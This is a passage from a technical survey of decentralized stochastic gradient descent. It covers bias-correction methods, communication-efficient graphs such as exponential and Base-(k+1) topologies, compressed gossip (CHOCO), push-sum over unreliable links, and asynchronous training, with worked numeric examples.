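after an ordinary D-SGD round at the start. At rest, the old and new values are equal, so the gradients cancel and the update reduces to averaging, which forces the nodes to agree. The ordinary first round fixes the point of agreement: it makes the mean move by exactly −η times the average gradient, and every later round preserves that relation. A node sends one vector per neighbour, as in D-SGD, and needs to keep only the combination xⱼ,old − ηgⱼ,old in addition to its parameters.

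This saving restricts D² to matrices W whose eigenvalues are all above −1/3. If the gradients are left out, a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ follows e(t+1) = λ(2e(t) − e(t−1)). At λ = −1/3 the pattern can flip its sign every round without shrinking, and below −1/3 it grows. A ring with an even number of nodes and weights of 1/3 is exactly at this limit, and the 64-node hypercube from the section on gossip is well below it, with a lowest eigenvalue of −0.71. Koloskova and colleagues add that it isn't clear how to apply D² to graphs that change over time. Bellet and colleagues also found D² numerically unstable on graphs other than rings. When rounding kept the rows and columns of W from summing to exactly one, the updates amplified the error until training diverged.

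RelaySum, which Vogels, He and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces gossip averaging with sums passed along a spanning tree. Each node sends each tree neighbour the sum of its own parameters after the latest local step and everything it received from its other neighbours in the previous round. On a line of three nodes, for example, node 2 sends node 3 its own parameters plus those that node 1 sent it a round earlier. Because a tree has no loops, every node's contribution reaches every other node exactly once, with a delay that grows with the distance between them. Each node divides the total by n to get an equal-weight average of the whole network that is partly out of date. Once the parameters stop changing, the delays make no difference, so all nodes compute the same average and no bias remains.

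| Method | Vectors sent to each neighbour per round | Vectors kept between rounds | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SGD | 1 | Parameters | Biased at a constant step size |
| Gradient tracking | 2 | Parameters, y and the last gradient | Sensitive to eigenvalues near −1 |
| D² | 1 | Parameters and one combined vector | Fixed graph, eigenvalues above −1/3 |
| RelaySum | 1 | Parameters and one message per tree neighbour | Needs a spanning tree, uses old values |

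On a ring, D-SGD already sends more bytes per round than an eight-node all-reduce, and gradient tracking doubles D-SGD's traffic. An all-reduce also introduces no bias that needs correcting. The usual remedy for uneven data in a datacentre would therefore be to shuffle the data or average exactly. The corrections are more useful where nodes must keep their data and can reach only a few other nodes.

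### When tracking amplifies noise

Tracking removes the bias by adding differences between successive gradients, which are noisy when the gradients are. An error that enters yᵢ in one round enters again with the opposite sign in the next, when the node subtracts its old gradient. For a pattern with an eigenvalue near 1, averaging barely changes the error in between, so the two nearly cancel. With an eigenvalue near −1, averaging flips the error's sign, so the two add up. The result keeps changing sign every round, and so does the disagreement in the parameters, so each round's contribution adds to the disagreement already there. The disagreement builds up over about 1/δ rounds, where δ is the distance of the eigenvalue from −1. Its size grows as 1/δ and its square as 1/δ². Since it lasts for about 1/δ rounds, the squared disagreement summed over rounds grows as 1/δ³.

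Earlier bounds for tracking contained this inverse cube, but it might have come from a loose proof. In tests on a 300-node ring, Koloskova and colleagues had found that even their own, milder bound appeared too pessimistic. Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking*, settled the question with a case they could solve exactly. Two nodes have the same quadratic loss, and each gives the other nearly all the weight, so that W has the eigenvalue −1 + δ. For small steps, the consensus error settles at

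η²σ² · (1 − δ)²/((2 − δ)δ³)

In simulations with 4,000 noise sequences, the measured values were within 0.6% of the exact ones. In a second construction, which works for any number of nodes divisible by four, the losses have uneven curvature and the amplified noise also reaches the mean of the parameters.

For a general symmetric W, Alghunaim and colleagues calculate how much noise each pattern of disagreement accumulates. Under D-SGD, a pattern with eigenvalue λ accumulates λ²/(1 − λ²), which Takezawa and colleagues average to obtain S. Tracking multiplies this amount by 2/(1 + λ)², which is about 1/2 for λ near 1, 2 for λ = 0, and 200 for λ = −0.9. The table gives the consensus error from noise for small steps, averaged over all patterns, in units of η²σ².

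| Graph | Lowest eigenvalue | D-SGD | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 16 nodes, weights of 1/3 | −0.33 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Hypercube, 64 nodes, weights of 1/7 | −0.71 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Two nodes, self-weight 0.05 | −0.90 | 2.13 | 426 |

On the ring, tracking accumulates less noise than D-SGD because slow patterns with eigenvalues near 1 dominate. On the hypercube, it accumulates more than three times as much noise as D-SGD, and over half of that comes from the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue. The figure of 426 holds only when steps are small compared with δ². If η times the curvature is 0.01, the figure falls to 160, which is still about 80 times D-SGD's value.

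Whether tracking is worth this noise depends on how much bias it removes. If the nodes' gradients differ steadily, with mean square ζ², in a pattern with eigenvalue λ, the difference adds about η²ζ²λ²/(1 − λ)² to D-SGD's consensus error. This is large for λ near 1 but always less than η²ζ²/4 for negative λ, because each averaging step reverses the accumulated disagreement, which then partly cancels against the new gradient differences. An eigenvalue near −1 therefore makes tracking noisy in a pattern where D-SGD has little bias to correct. For the two nodes with self-weight 0.05, tracking gives a smaller consensus error only if ζ² exceeds about 1,900σ². On the hypercube, the threshold is 0.08σ² if the differences lie in the slowest positive pattern and 2.7σ² if they lie in the lowest negative one.

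Replacing W by (W + I)/2, which halves every weight between nodes, removes the worst case by making all eigenvalues non-negative, and it at most halves the gap at 1. For the two nodes, the factor of 426 drops to 0.002. On the hypercube it only falls from 0.67 to 0.50, because slower averaging offsets part of the gain. Plain D-SGD therefore still accumulates less noise there. The change also satisfies the eigenvalue condition of D².

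The exact results are for strongly convex losses, and the corrections have performed less well on neural networks than the theory suggests. Dandi and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, wrote in 2022 that neither D² nor tracking had matched D-SGD in practice despite better guarantees. Bellet and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had tested such corrected methods on networks of at most a few tens of nodes. Takezawa and colleagues point to evidence that real datasets are often only moderately heterogeneous. With noisy gradients and similar data across nodes, D-SGD's bias may be too small to justify sending a second vector in every message.

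## How can the nodes communicate less?

A node's traffic per gradient step is the number of neighbours it sends to, times the size of each message, divided by the number of gradient steps between exchanges. A designer can therefore reduce traffic by having nodes send to fewer neighbours, send smaller messages, or exchange less often. Each change weakens the averaging, but some weaken it far less than others for the same reduction in traffic.

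### The exponential graph

In the static exponential graph, the nodes form a circle and each receives from the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead. Each node therefore has ⌈log₂ n⌉ neighbours, where the brackets mean rounding up. It gives weight 1/(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) to itself and to each neighbour. The links run one way, so W isn't symmetric, but its rows and columns each sum to one. Ying and colleagues proved that the spectral gap is 2/(1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉) for even n and a little smaller for odd n. This matches the hypercube's gap without restricting n to powers of two.

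With 64 nodes, each node still sends six vectors per round. In the one-peer version, the nodes take the distances in turn, one per round, so each node sends only one vector. Each node then takes the plain average of its own vector and that of the node at that round's distance.

With 8 nodes, three rounds give the exact average:

1. At distance 1, node 1 averages with node 2 and then holds the mean of nodes 1 and 2. Node 3 likewise holds the mean of nodes 3 and 4.
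2. At distance 2, node 1 averages with node 3 and then holds the mean of nodes 1 to 4. Node 5 holds the mean of nodes 5 to 8.
3. At distance 4, node 1 averages with node 5 and then holds the mean of all eight.

The same happens at every node, because each number from 0 to 7 can be made by adding 1, 2 and 4, using each at most once, in exactly one way. Every starting value therefore reaches every node by exactly one route, with weight 1/8. The distances can come in any order, but each must occur once.

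The argument fails if n isn't a power of two. With 6 nodes, the sums 6 and 7 wrap around the circle to 0 and 1. After three rounds, a node gives weight 1/4 each to its own starting value and the next node's, and 1/8 to each of the other four. Ying and colleagues tested various other sizes numerically and found that none gave exact averaging.

On the one-peer graph, D-SGD spreads each round's gradients evenly over the network within log₂ n rounds. Ying and colleagues proved that its transient phase is therefore of the same order as the static graph's, n³ log₂² n for identical data, although each node sends only one vector per round.

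They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 32 nodes of eight GPUs each, using D-SGD with momentum. The one-peer graph reached 76.30% accuracy in 1.5 hours and the static graph 76.28% in 2.5 hours. A ring took 1.8 hours and reached 75.58%. Random pairings were as fast as the one-peer graph but reached only 75.83%.

### Random pairings and random shifts

Random pairings work for any even n and, as the section on gossip noted, roughly halve the expected squared disagreement in each round. The exact figure follows from looking at one pair. If nodes i and j deviate from the network's mean by eᵢ and eⱼ, their squared deviations after they average fully add up to

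(eᵢ + eⱼ)²/2 = (eᵢ² + eⱼ²)/2 + eᵢeⱼ

The deviations of all nodes sum to zero, so a random partner of node i has an expected deviation of −eᵢ/(n−1). The products are therefore slightly negative on average, and the expected squared disagreement falls to (n−2)/(2(n−1)) of its previous value. The mixing parameter is

p = n/(2(n−1))

Cagnasso and colleagues derive the same value. The 2020 unified theory of D-SGD suggests order 1/n for such schemes, but it bases that estimate on an incorrect value for a single random pair.

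Cagnasso and colleagues also analyse a randomly reordered ring, in which each node adds half of its own value to a quarter of each of its two neighbours' values. One round leaves about 3/8 of the squared disagreement, compared with 1/2 for a pairing. But each node sends two vectors in that round, and with the same communication two successive pairings would leave only 1/4.

*Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with O(1) Consensus Rate* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses random shifts instead of pairings. In each round, all nodes draw the same random distance u, and each averages with the node u places away. If every distance is possible, the expected squared disagreement at least halves each round, even when n is odd. With two-way links, the guaranteed reduction is only a third, because some nodes may have no partner in a given round. These one-peer graphs are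 called EquiDyn and belong to the EquiTopo family. The family also includes EquiStatic graphs, which use one fixed set of shifts in every round. About ln n shifts are enough to keep the spectral gap above a chosen constant for any n.

Exact averaging matters less in D-SGD than in gossip alone. After s rounds on the one-peer exponential graph, each node holds an equal mixture of 2ˢ nodes' noise from a given step, with variance σ²(1/2ˢ − 1/n) around the network's mean. For 32 nodes and small steps, summing over the rounds gives a consensus error from noise of 0.81η²σ², compared with 0.91η²σ² for random pairings and 3.5η²σ² for a ring. Random pairings are nearly as good as the exponential graph by this measure, so consensus error from noise doesn't readily explain the half-point difference on ImageNet.

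### Exact averaging for any number of nodes

*Beyond Exponential Graph* (Takezawa, Sato and colleagues, 2023) removed the requirement that the number of nodes, n, be a power of two. Its Base-(k+1) graph is a sequence of graphs in which each node has at most k neighbours, and the nodes reach the exact average after at most 2 log_{k+1}(n) + 2 rounds for any n.

For five nodes and k = 1, the method sets aside one node and treats the other four as a group. Suppose the four hold 0, 4, 8 and 12 and the fifth holds 16, so the overall mean is 8. After two rounds of pairwise averaging, each of the four holds the group's mean, 6. In the third round, the fifth node exchanges values with one of the four, and each gives weight 4/5 to the value it receives. The fifth node then holds the overall mean, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8, and its partner holds 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 16 = 14. The group now holds 6, 6, 6 and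 14, whose mean is 8, so two more rounds of pairwise averaging bring all four nodes to 8.

Takezawa and colleagues tested these graphs on image classification with 25 nodes. When the nodes held very different data, the one-neighbour version ended with accuracy similar to or higher than that of the static exponential graph, which needs five neighbours. Versions with two to four neighbours did better than all the older graphs. When the nodes held similar data, the choice of graph made little difference.

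### Using given links less often

The graphs described so far require that any two nodes can connect. In *Matcha*, Wang, Sahu and colleagues (2019) developed MATCHA, a method that starts from a given network and selects which of its links to use in each round. It divides the links into matchings, which are sets of links that share no nodes and so can operate at the same time. The number of matchings is the largest number of neighbours any node has, or one more. Before training, MATCHA assigns each matching a probability of being active in a round. It solves a convex problem to find the probabilities that maximise the algebraic connectivity of the expected graph within a communication budget.

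For example, suppose a graph consists of two triangles joined by a single link. Its seven links split into three matchings, one of which contains the connecting link. With a budget of half the full communication, the best activation probabilities are about 0.69 for that matching and 0.41 for each of the others. This gives an algebraic connectivity of 0.237, compared with 0.219 if every matching is active half the time.

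On a random graph of eight nodes, Wang and colleagues found that MATCHA with half the communication of ordinary D-SGD had nearly the same training loss after each pass through the data. With 2% of the communication, it reached a training loss of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, in about a fifth of the time. At equal communication budgets, it consistently did better than communicating over the whole graph every few steps.

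| Graph | Neighbours per round | Mixing | Condition on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static exponential | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | Gap of 2/(1 + ⌈log₂ n⌉) for even n | None |
| One-peer exponential | 1 | Exact after log₂ n rounds | Power of two |
| EquiStatic | Order ln n | Gap bounded below by a constant | None |
| EquiDyn | At most 1 | p of at least 1/2 (one-way) or 1/3 (two-way) | None |
| Base-(k+1) | At most k | Exact after at most 2 log_{k+1}(n) + 2 rounds | None |
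| Random pairings | 1 | p = n/(2(n−1)) | Even |
| MATCHA | Set by the budget | Depends on the network and budget | None, but the network must be connected |

### Taking several steps between exchanges

Nodes can also keep the graph and exchange parameters only after every τ gradient steps. Koloskova and colleagues cover these local steps in their 2020 theory by requiring only that the averaging within each block of τ steps reduces expected squared disagreement by the fraction p. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average squared gradient becomes

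√(Lσ²F₀/(nT)) + ((τσ²/p + τ²ζ²/p²)L²F₀²/T²)^(1/3) + τLF₀/(pT)

where T counts gradient steps. The number of local steps appears only in the ratio τ/p, so taking twice as many has the same effect on the bound as halving p. The first term contains neither, so after a long enough run the nodes can exchange less often without needing more gradient steps. The factor 1 − p from the earlier bound is missing because nodes move apart between exchanges even if each exchange averages exactly.

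This separation, often called client drift, builds up in the same way as disagreement on a sparse graph, with τ in place of 1/p. Noise adds about η²τσ² to a node's squared displacement, and heterogeneity adds about η²τ²ζ². In the bound, the transient phase grows as n³τ²/p² for identical data and as τ⁴ for very different data.

The two-node example from the previous section shows the effect of different data. The losses are (x − 1)²/2 and 3(x + 1)²/2, and their average is lowest at −0.5. With η = 0.1 and exact averaging after every step, the nodes settle at −0.5. With 5 local steps between averages they settle at −0.34, and with 20 at −0.06. As τ grows, each node gets closer to its own minimum before the exchange, so the average approaches 0, the midpoint between the two minima. With 5 local steps and a smaller step size of 0.01, the nodes settle at about −0.485, but progress is slower.

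Local steps don't always save communication. For strongly convex losses, the bound on the number of gradient steps includes terms of order τ√L·ζ/(μp√ε) and τL/(μp). Nodes communicate once every τ steps, so the number of exchanges due to these terms doesn't depend on τ. When either term dominates, extra local steps add computation without reducing the number of exchanges. Local steps save communication when gradient noise dominates, because the total number of gradient steps then barely depends on τ.

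Nodes that exchange at random, with probability 1/τ after each step, converge at the same rate as nodes that exchange on a fixed schedule. Local steps can also be used with any of the graphs above, as in GASLoC, Cagnasso and colleagues' system for training language models.

### Why compressing the parameters fails

To send smaller messages, a node can transmit only some entries of its vector or use fewer bits for each. Write Q(x) for the compressed version of x. Koloskova and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on compressed communication, measure its quality by the largest ω for which

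E‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − ω)‖x‖²

at every x. Without compression, ω = 1. If Q keeps k of d entries, either at random or by choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero, then ω = k/d.

Suppose two nodes already agree, each holding the vector (10, 10), and average with equal weights. Each can send only one entry, so node 1 sends (10, 0) and node 2 sends (0, 10). If each node averages its own full vector with the message it receives, node 1 gets (5, 10) and node 2 gets (10, 5). Their mean falls from (10, 10) to (7.5, 7.5).

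In a second scheme, each node adds half of the difference between the compressed vector it received and its own, which preserves the mean. Node 1 then moves to (5, 15) and node 2 to (15, 5). The mean is correct, but the nodes started with identical parameters and now disagree. The error is proportional to the size of the parameters, which doesn't shrink as the nodes come together, so the error recurs in every round.

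Koloskova and colleagues saw both problems when averaging vectors of 2,000 entries on a 25-node ring. When nodes sent 8 bits per entry, neither scheme got the mean squared error below about 0.00001. When they sent only 1% of the entries, the first scheme quickly drove all values to zero and the second diverged.

### CHOCO

CHOCO avoids this by compressing changes instead of parameters. Besides its true parameters xᵢ, each node has a public copy x̂ᵢ, an approximation that its neighbours also hold. All public copies start at zero. A round of CHOCO-SGD has four steps:

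1. Node i takes an ordinary gradient step: xᵢ ← xᵢ − ηgᵢ.
2. It compresses the difference between its parameters and its public copy, qᵢ = Q(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), and sends qᵢ to its neighbours.
3. Node i and its neighbours all update the public copy in the same way: x̂ᵢ ← x̂ᵢ + qᵢ.
4. Node i moves towards its neighbours' public copies: xᵢ ← xᵢ + γ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (x̂ⱼ − x̂ᵢ).

Leaving out the first step gives CHOCO-Gossip, which only averages. Because W is symmetric, the movements in step 4 sum to zero across the network, so the mean stays the same. Anything that compression omits remains in the difference xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, so a later message can include it. As the nodes approach agreement and the public copies catch up, the differences go to zero, and so does the compression error. If the two nodes in the example hold (10, 10) and their public copies do too, both messages are zero and no values change.

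The consensus step size γ, which is at most 1, limits how far nodes move in response to inaccurate copies. In the averaging experiment, the best value of γ was 1 when nodes sent 8-bit entries, 0.046 when they sent the largest 1% of entries, and 0.011 when they sent a random 1%. With γ = 1 and no compression, CHOCO-SGD is ordinary D-SGD.

For CHOCO-Gossip, Koloskova and colleagues proved that the squared error, including the error in the public copies, shrinks by at least the factor 1 − δ²ω/82 per round, where δ is the spectral gap. This is the first such guarantee for compressed gossip with any ω above zero, but it is very pessimistic. For the 25-node ring and ω = 0.01, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after about 130 million rounds, compared with 163 for exact gossip. In the experiment, sending a random 1% of the entries took about 100 times as many rounds as exact gossip, so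 the compression left the total amount of data sent about the same.

Compression helped much more in training. For strongly convex losses, the expected excess loss of CHOCO-SGD after T rounds is of order

σ²/(μnT) + LG²/(μ²ω²δ⁴T²) + G²/(μω³δ⁶T³)

where G² bounds the expected squared size of the stochastic gradients. Compression doesn't affect the first term, so the method eventually has the same linear speedup as centralised SGD. However, sending 1% of the entries multiplies the second term by 10,000. In experiments with logistic regression on a nine-node ring, where most nodes held examples of only one class, CHOCO-SGD with a random 1% of the entries did almost as well per round as exact D-SGD. It therefore needed about 100 times less communication.

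A direct implementation uses memory to store a public copy for every neighbour, but a node can instead keep three vectors: its parameters, its own public copy and the weighted sum of the copies in its neighbourhood. That sum applies only to one set of neighbours, and a new neighbour would lack the history needed to interpret a compressed difference. CHOCO therefore doesn't combine easily with random pairings or other changing graphs.

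### Spending a fixed number of bytes

Suppose each of 64 nodes may send an average of one-eighth of a parameter vector per gradient step. It could send a full vector to one neighbour every eight steps, or to two neighbours every sixteen. We can compare these options by their values of τ/p, where lower is better, because the effect of incomplete averaging in the 2020 bound depends only on this ratio for given data.

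| Averaging method, 64 nodes | Vectors sent per exchange | Steps between exchanges | τ/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 16 | 2,496 |
| Torus | 4 | 32 | 145 |
| Static exponential | 6 | 48 | 98 |
| One-peer exponential | 1 | 8 | 48 |
| Random pairings | 1 | 8 | 15.75 |
| Ring all-reduce | 1.97 | 15.75 | 15.75 |

The one-peer exponential graph has p = 1 only over a full cycle of six exchanges, or 48 steps, so its value is higher than that of random pairings. The bound does not account for the noise that the earlier exchanges remove, and on ImageNet the order was reversed.

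For any even n, random pairings and ring all-reduce remove the same fraction of disagreement per vector sent. An all-reduce sends 2(n−1)/n vectors per node and removes all disagreement, while a pairing sends one vector per node and removes a fraction n/(2(n−1)) of it. By this bound, gossip has no advantage over all-reduce in bytes, even with the best mixing, so any advantage must come from lower latency or less waiting.

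Sending smaller messages weakens the convergence bound about as much as sending messages less often. Sending 1% of the entries or taking 100 local steps reduces traffic a hundredfold, and either one multiplies the heterogeneity part of the strongly convex bound by about 10,000. The known guarantee for compression also depends more strongly on the spectral gap. Local steps reduce start-up latency as well as bytes, because the nodes send fewer messages. Compression reduces only the bytes, and Wang and colleagues point out that encoding and decoding take time in every round.

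With the same one-eighth of a vector per exchange, a node can instead send 6.25% of the entries to each of two neighbours or 3.125% to each of four. Sending such sparse messages to changing neighbours requires a different method from CHOCO. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), nodes send selected parameter values that any receiver can use without a stored copy. In the paper's language-model experiments, sending sparse messages to more neighbours gave a lower loss than sending full messages to a few, and used less data.

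## What happens when links fail, messages are lost or nodes are slow?

A link that fails for one round has the same effect as a link that MATCHA leaves unused, if both nodes detect the failure. Each node then adds the weight it would have given the other to its own, so W stays symmetric and the network's mean doesn't change. The only effect is slower averaging. A failure that only one node detects is worse because it shifts the mean.

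### How much connection is enough

The condition that Koloskova and colleagues use for local steps also covers failing links. It requires averaging to reduce the expected disagreement between nodes only over each window of τ rounds. No single round therefore has to connect the whole network, and even one random exchange per round is enough.

Suppose that each link has weight w and works with probability q, independently in every round. For a pattern of disagreement with Laplacian eigenvalue μ, one round leaves an expected fraction

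(1 − wqμ)² + 2w²q(1 − q)μ

of the squared disagreement. Averaging with the mean weight wq would leave the first part, and the randomness of the failures adds the second.

On a 16-node ring with weights of 1/3, the slowest pattern has μ = 0.152, and p is 0.099 if every link works. If links fail 10% of the time, p falls to 0.086, and if they fail half the time, it falls to 0.042. At that failure rate, the working links connect all 16 nodes in only about one round in 3,900, but averaging takes only about two and a half times as many rounds as it does with no failures.

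Control theorists often assume instead that the links working during each block of B rounds together connect every node to every other. Nedić and colleagues prove that nodes reach agreement under this assumption. Their result also covers one-way links and failures that aren't random, but the guaranteed speed is very low. If every positive weight is at least α, the gap between the largest and smallest values shrinks by at least a fraction 2α^(nB) every nB rounds. For the 16-node ring with perfect links, this guarantees only a reduction of about one part in 20 million over 16 rounds, although even the slowest pattern of disagreement shrinks by more than half in that time. Independent random failures don't satisfy the assumption for any fixed B, because a link can fail any number of times in a row.

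### One lost message

Suppose node 1 holds 0, node 2 holds 8, and they average with equal weights. Node 1 receives the 8 and moves to 4, but the network drops the message to node 2, which stays at 8. The mean rises from 4 to 6. If the next exchange works, both nodes move to 6, and further averaging can't recover the original mean of 4.

In general, when node i misses a message from node j, the mean shifts by Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)/n. In D-SGD, later gradient steps pull the mean back towards the minimum, so the effect of a single lost message fades. Repeatedly losing messages in one direction causes a lasting bias. If node 1 receives every message and node 2 only half of them, node 2's data count twice as much as node 1's in the long run. In the earlier two-node example with losses (x − 1)²/2 and 3(x + 1)²/2, the nodes would then settle near −0.71 for small steps, instead of −0.5. A smaller step size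 doesn't remove this bias, because it shrinks the gradient steps and the shifts from lost messages in the same proportion.

If losses are equally likely in both directions, the shifts cancel on average but still add noise. *Robust Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient-Push* (Spiridonoff, Olshevsky and Paschalidis, 2018) cites a proof that distributed gradient descent doesn't match its centralised counterpart if the columns of W sum to one only in expectation.

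### Push-sum for one-way links

Some links are permanently one-way. For example, a radio with a strong transmitter can reach a weaker one that can't reply. Nedić and colleagues point out that no deterministic rule can guarantee the exact average on such graphs if nodes only broadcast values and update from what they receive. The usual remedy is to assume that each sender knows how many nodes receive its messages.

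Push-sum uses this knowledge to divide values among receivers. Each node holds a value xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. It splits both into shares, keeps one share of each and sends the rest to its outgoing neighbours. It then adds the shares it receives to those it kept, which gives its new xᵢ and wᵢ, and estimates the average as xᵢ/wᵢ. Each node's shares add up to what it held before the split, so the network's total value and total weight never change. One-way links may still concentrate value at some nodes, but they concentrate weight there in the same way, so dividing by the weight corrects the estimate.

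In the table, two nodes take turns sending half of what they hold.

| Step | Node 1 (x, w) | Node 2 (x, w) | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 8, 1 | 0 and 8 |
| Node 2 sends | 4, 1.5 | 4, 0.5 | 2.67 and 8 |
| Node 1 sends | 2, 0.75 | 6, 1.25 | 2.67 and 4.8 |
| Node 2 sends | 5, 1.375 | 3, 0.625 | 3.64 and 4.8 |

The values always add up to 8 and the weights to 2, and both estimates approach 4.

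Assran, Loizou and colleagues applied this to neural networks in *Stochastic Gradient Push for Distributed Deep Learning* (2018). In stochastic gradient push (SGP), a node computes its gradient at the ratio zᵢ = xᵢ/wᵢ, subtracts η times the gradient from xᵢ, and then takes one push-sum step. If the weights between nodes are symmetric, every wᵢ stays at 1 and the method becomes D-SGD. For smooth non-convex losses, they proved that SGP matches the 1/√(nT) rate of data-parallel SGD after enough rounds, provided that the links in each block of B rounds together connect the network.

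The proof also allows messages to arrive late, as long as the delay has an upper limit. A node can therefore compute its next gradient while messages are in transit. Correcting for the weights still matters, because a late message delays weight as well as value. In an ImageNet run on 16 machines with messages one step late, SGP reached 75.7% validation accuracy with the correction and 75.3% without it. Training accuracy differed more, at 77.1% with the correction and 75.4% without it.

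### Recovering what lost messages carried

Push-sum tolerates late messages but not lost ones, because a sender gives away part of its value, whereas in ordinary averaging sending leaves the value unchanged. If the network drops the first message in the table, node 2 still goes down to (4, 0.5) while node 1 stays at (0, 1). The totals are then 4 and 1.5, so the nodes will agree on 2.67 instead of 4.

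Gerencsér and Hendrickx (2015), in *Push sum with transmission failures*, proved that nodes running push-sum still reach agreement exponentially fast when messages are lost, but on a random weighted average of their starting values. For two nodes that start at 0 and 8 and lose 10% of messages, their lower bound on the root-mean-square error is about 0.32, and their simulations closely followed the bound. In simulations with five fully connected nodes, push-sum was faster than a one-way version of ordinary gossip at equal accuracy, except at extremely high loss rates.

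Training makes the problem worse because each lost message lowers the network's total weight, and a gradient step changes the ratio xᵢ/wᵢ by η/wᵢ times the gradient. If nodes send half of what they hold each round and the network drops 1% of messages, the total weight halves about every 140 rounds, and the effective step size doubles in the same time.

Running sums solve this problem. Each node sends the total of all the shares it has ever tried to send to a neighbour, instead of only the latest share. The receiver subtracts the last total it received and adds the difference to what it holds. Suppose that node 2 first sends the total (4, 0.5), which the network drops. Node 2 then halves its remaining (4, 0.5) and sends the new total, (6, 0.75). Node 1 has received no earlier total, so it adds the full amount and holds (6, 1.75), while node 2 holds (2, 0.25). The network's totals are 8 and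 2 again.

In their proof, Spiridonoff and colleagues imagine an extra node on each link that holds the missing shares until a message gets through, so the unreliable network behaves like a larger one that loses nothing. Olshevsky, Paschalidis and Spiridonoff (2018), in *Fully Asynchronous Push-Sum With Growing Intercommunication Intervals*, showed that the nodes still reach the exact average if the gaps between successful messages grow without limit, as long as they grow slowly enough.

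The messages are no larger, but a node must store its own running total and the latest total it received from each incoming neighbour. A node with six incoming neighbours therefore stores seven extra parameter vectors. The totals also keep growing, which causes rounding errors. After 100,000 rounds of sending half of each parameter's value, a node's total is about 50,000 times as large as the parameters, and storing it in 32-bit numbers would round it by up to about 0.3% of a parameter's value.

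Spiridonoff and colleagues combined running sums with gradient steps for strongly convex losses. If all nodes have the same loss, the expected squared distance from the minimum after T iterations is

Uσ²/(nμ²T) + a term of order 1/T^1.5

where U is the largest number of iterations between two updates of any node. Lost and delayed messages affect only the second term, so over a long run they don't remove the benefit of having n nodes. How long that takes is unclear, because the paper leaves the size of the second term for future work. The theorem also assumes that no link fails more than a fixed number of times in a row.

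### Slow nodes

To stop one slow node from delaying the rest, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the common rounds. In their method, AD-PSGD, every worker repeats four steps at its own speed:

1. It reads its current parameters and draws a minibatch.
2. It computes a gradient at those parameters.
3. It picks a random neighbour, and both replace their parameters with the mean of the two.
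4. It subtracts η times the gradient from its parameters.

Other workers may average with this one while it is computing. The gradient then belongs to older parameters than those it changes.

The exchange in step 3 has to update both workers at the same time, which can cause a deadlock. If worker A is waiting for B, B for C and C for A, none of them can continue. Lian and colleagues avoid this by dividing the workers into active ones, which start exchanges, and passive ones, which respond. Links run only between the two groups, so workers can't end up waiting for each other in a circle.

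Asynchrony also changes the objective. AD-PSGD minimises an average of the local losses weighted by each worker's share of the updates. If node 1 in the two-node example works twice as fast as node 2, the minimum moves from −0.5 to −0.2. Lian and colleagues suggest letting all workers sample from the same data, or giving each worker an amount of data that matches its speed.

In their convergence theorem, delay determines how long training must run before the bound applies, but doesn't appear in the leading term of the error. If a gradient can be up to Δ updates old, the total number of updates must be at least of order Δ⁴. This requirement is very pessimistic for a network with one slow worker. If one of 16 workers is 100 times slower than the rest, the others make about 1,500 updates while it computes one gradient, so Δ⁴ is about five trillion.

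In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with such a worker, AD-PSGD still converged steadily. A pass through the data took 1.33 seconds, compared with 1.22 when all workers were equally fast. For synchronous D-SGD, the time rose from 1.45 to 100.4 seconds. But a worker that slow makes only about one update in 1,500, so the model would learn very little from any data that only this worker held.

The theorem treats the choice of which worker updates next as an independent random draw, which is only roughly true of real machines. *Asynchronous SGD on Graphs* (Even, Koloskova and Massoulié, 2023) proves convergence under much milder assumptions about communication and computation. Its framework covers asynchronous versions of D-SGD, SGD with local steps and some federated methods, and its rates match or improve on the best earlier rates for these methods.

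Assran and Rabbat's *Asynchronous Gradient-Push* (2018) studies asynchronous training over one-way links for strongly convex losses. Its method converges to the minimum if all nodes work at the same rate. If their rates differ, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the minimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the degree of asynchrony. Spiridonoff and colleagues adjust the step sizes to compensate for unequal update rates, so their nodes still converge to the minimum.

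### Nodes that crash for good

When a node crashes permanently, its local loss drops out of the objective, and the other nodes minimise the average of the remaining losses. In the first section's three-node line, the targets were 0, 3 and 9 and the minimum was at 4. If node 3 crashes, the minimum moves to 1.5. If node 2 crashes, the graph splits, and the other two nodes train separately towards 0 and 9. If all nodes share the same data, a crash only reduces computing power, as long as the graph stays connected.

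Sparse graphs split easily. One crash turns a 16-node ring into a line of 15 nodes and lowers the spectral gap from 0.051 to 0.015. If a second node crashes at random, the line has an 87% chance of splitting.

A node can't tell from silence alone whether a neighbour has crashed or is slow. In synchronous training it needs a time limit, after which it continues and adds the neighbour's averaging weight to its own. If the slow neighbour did receive this node's message, the exchange was one-sided and the mean shifts, as in the example with 0 and 8. Running sums don't help after a permanent crash, because no later message will deliver the missing shares. Unlike a crashed node, one that sends false values keeps affecting its neighbours.

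### Moshpit averaging

*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) limits the damage one failed node can do by dividing the nodes into small groups that change every round. Each group runs its own all-reduce, so if a member fails, only that group misses a round of averaging.

With nine nodes in a 3 × 3 grid, for example, the nodes average within each row and then within each column, after which every node has the exact average. In general, Mᵈ nodes in groups of M need d rounds if nothing fails. No central coordinator assigns the groups. During an all-reduce, each member averages a different chunk of the vector, and the chunk's number helps determine the member's next group, so two nodes that have just averaged together go to different groups. Nodes find their new partners through a distributed hash table, a directory they store jointly.

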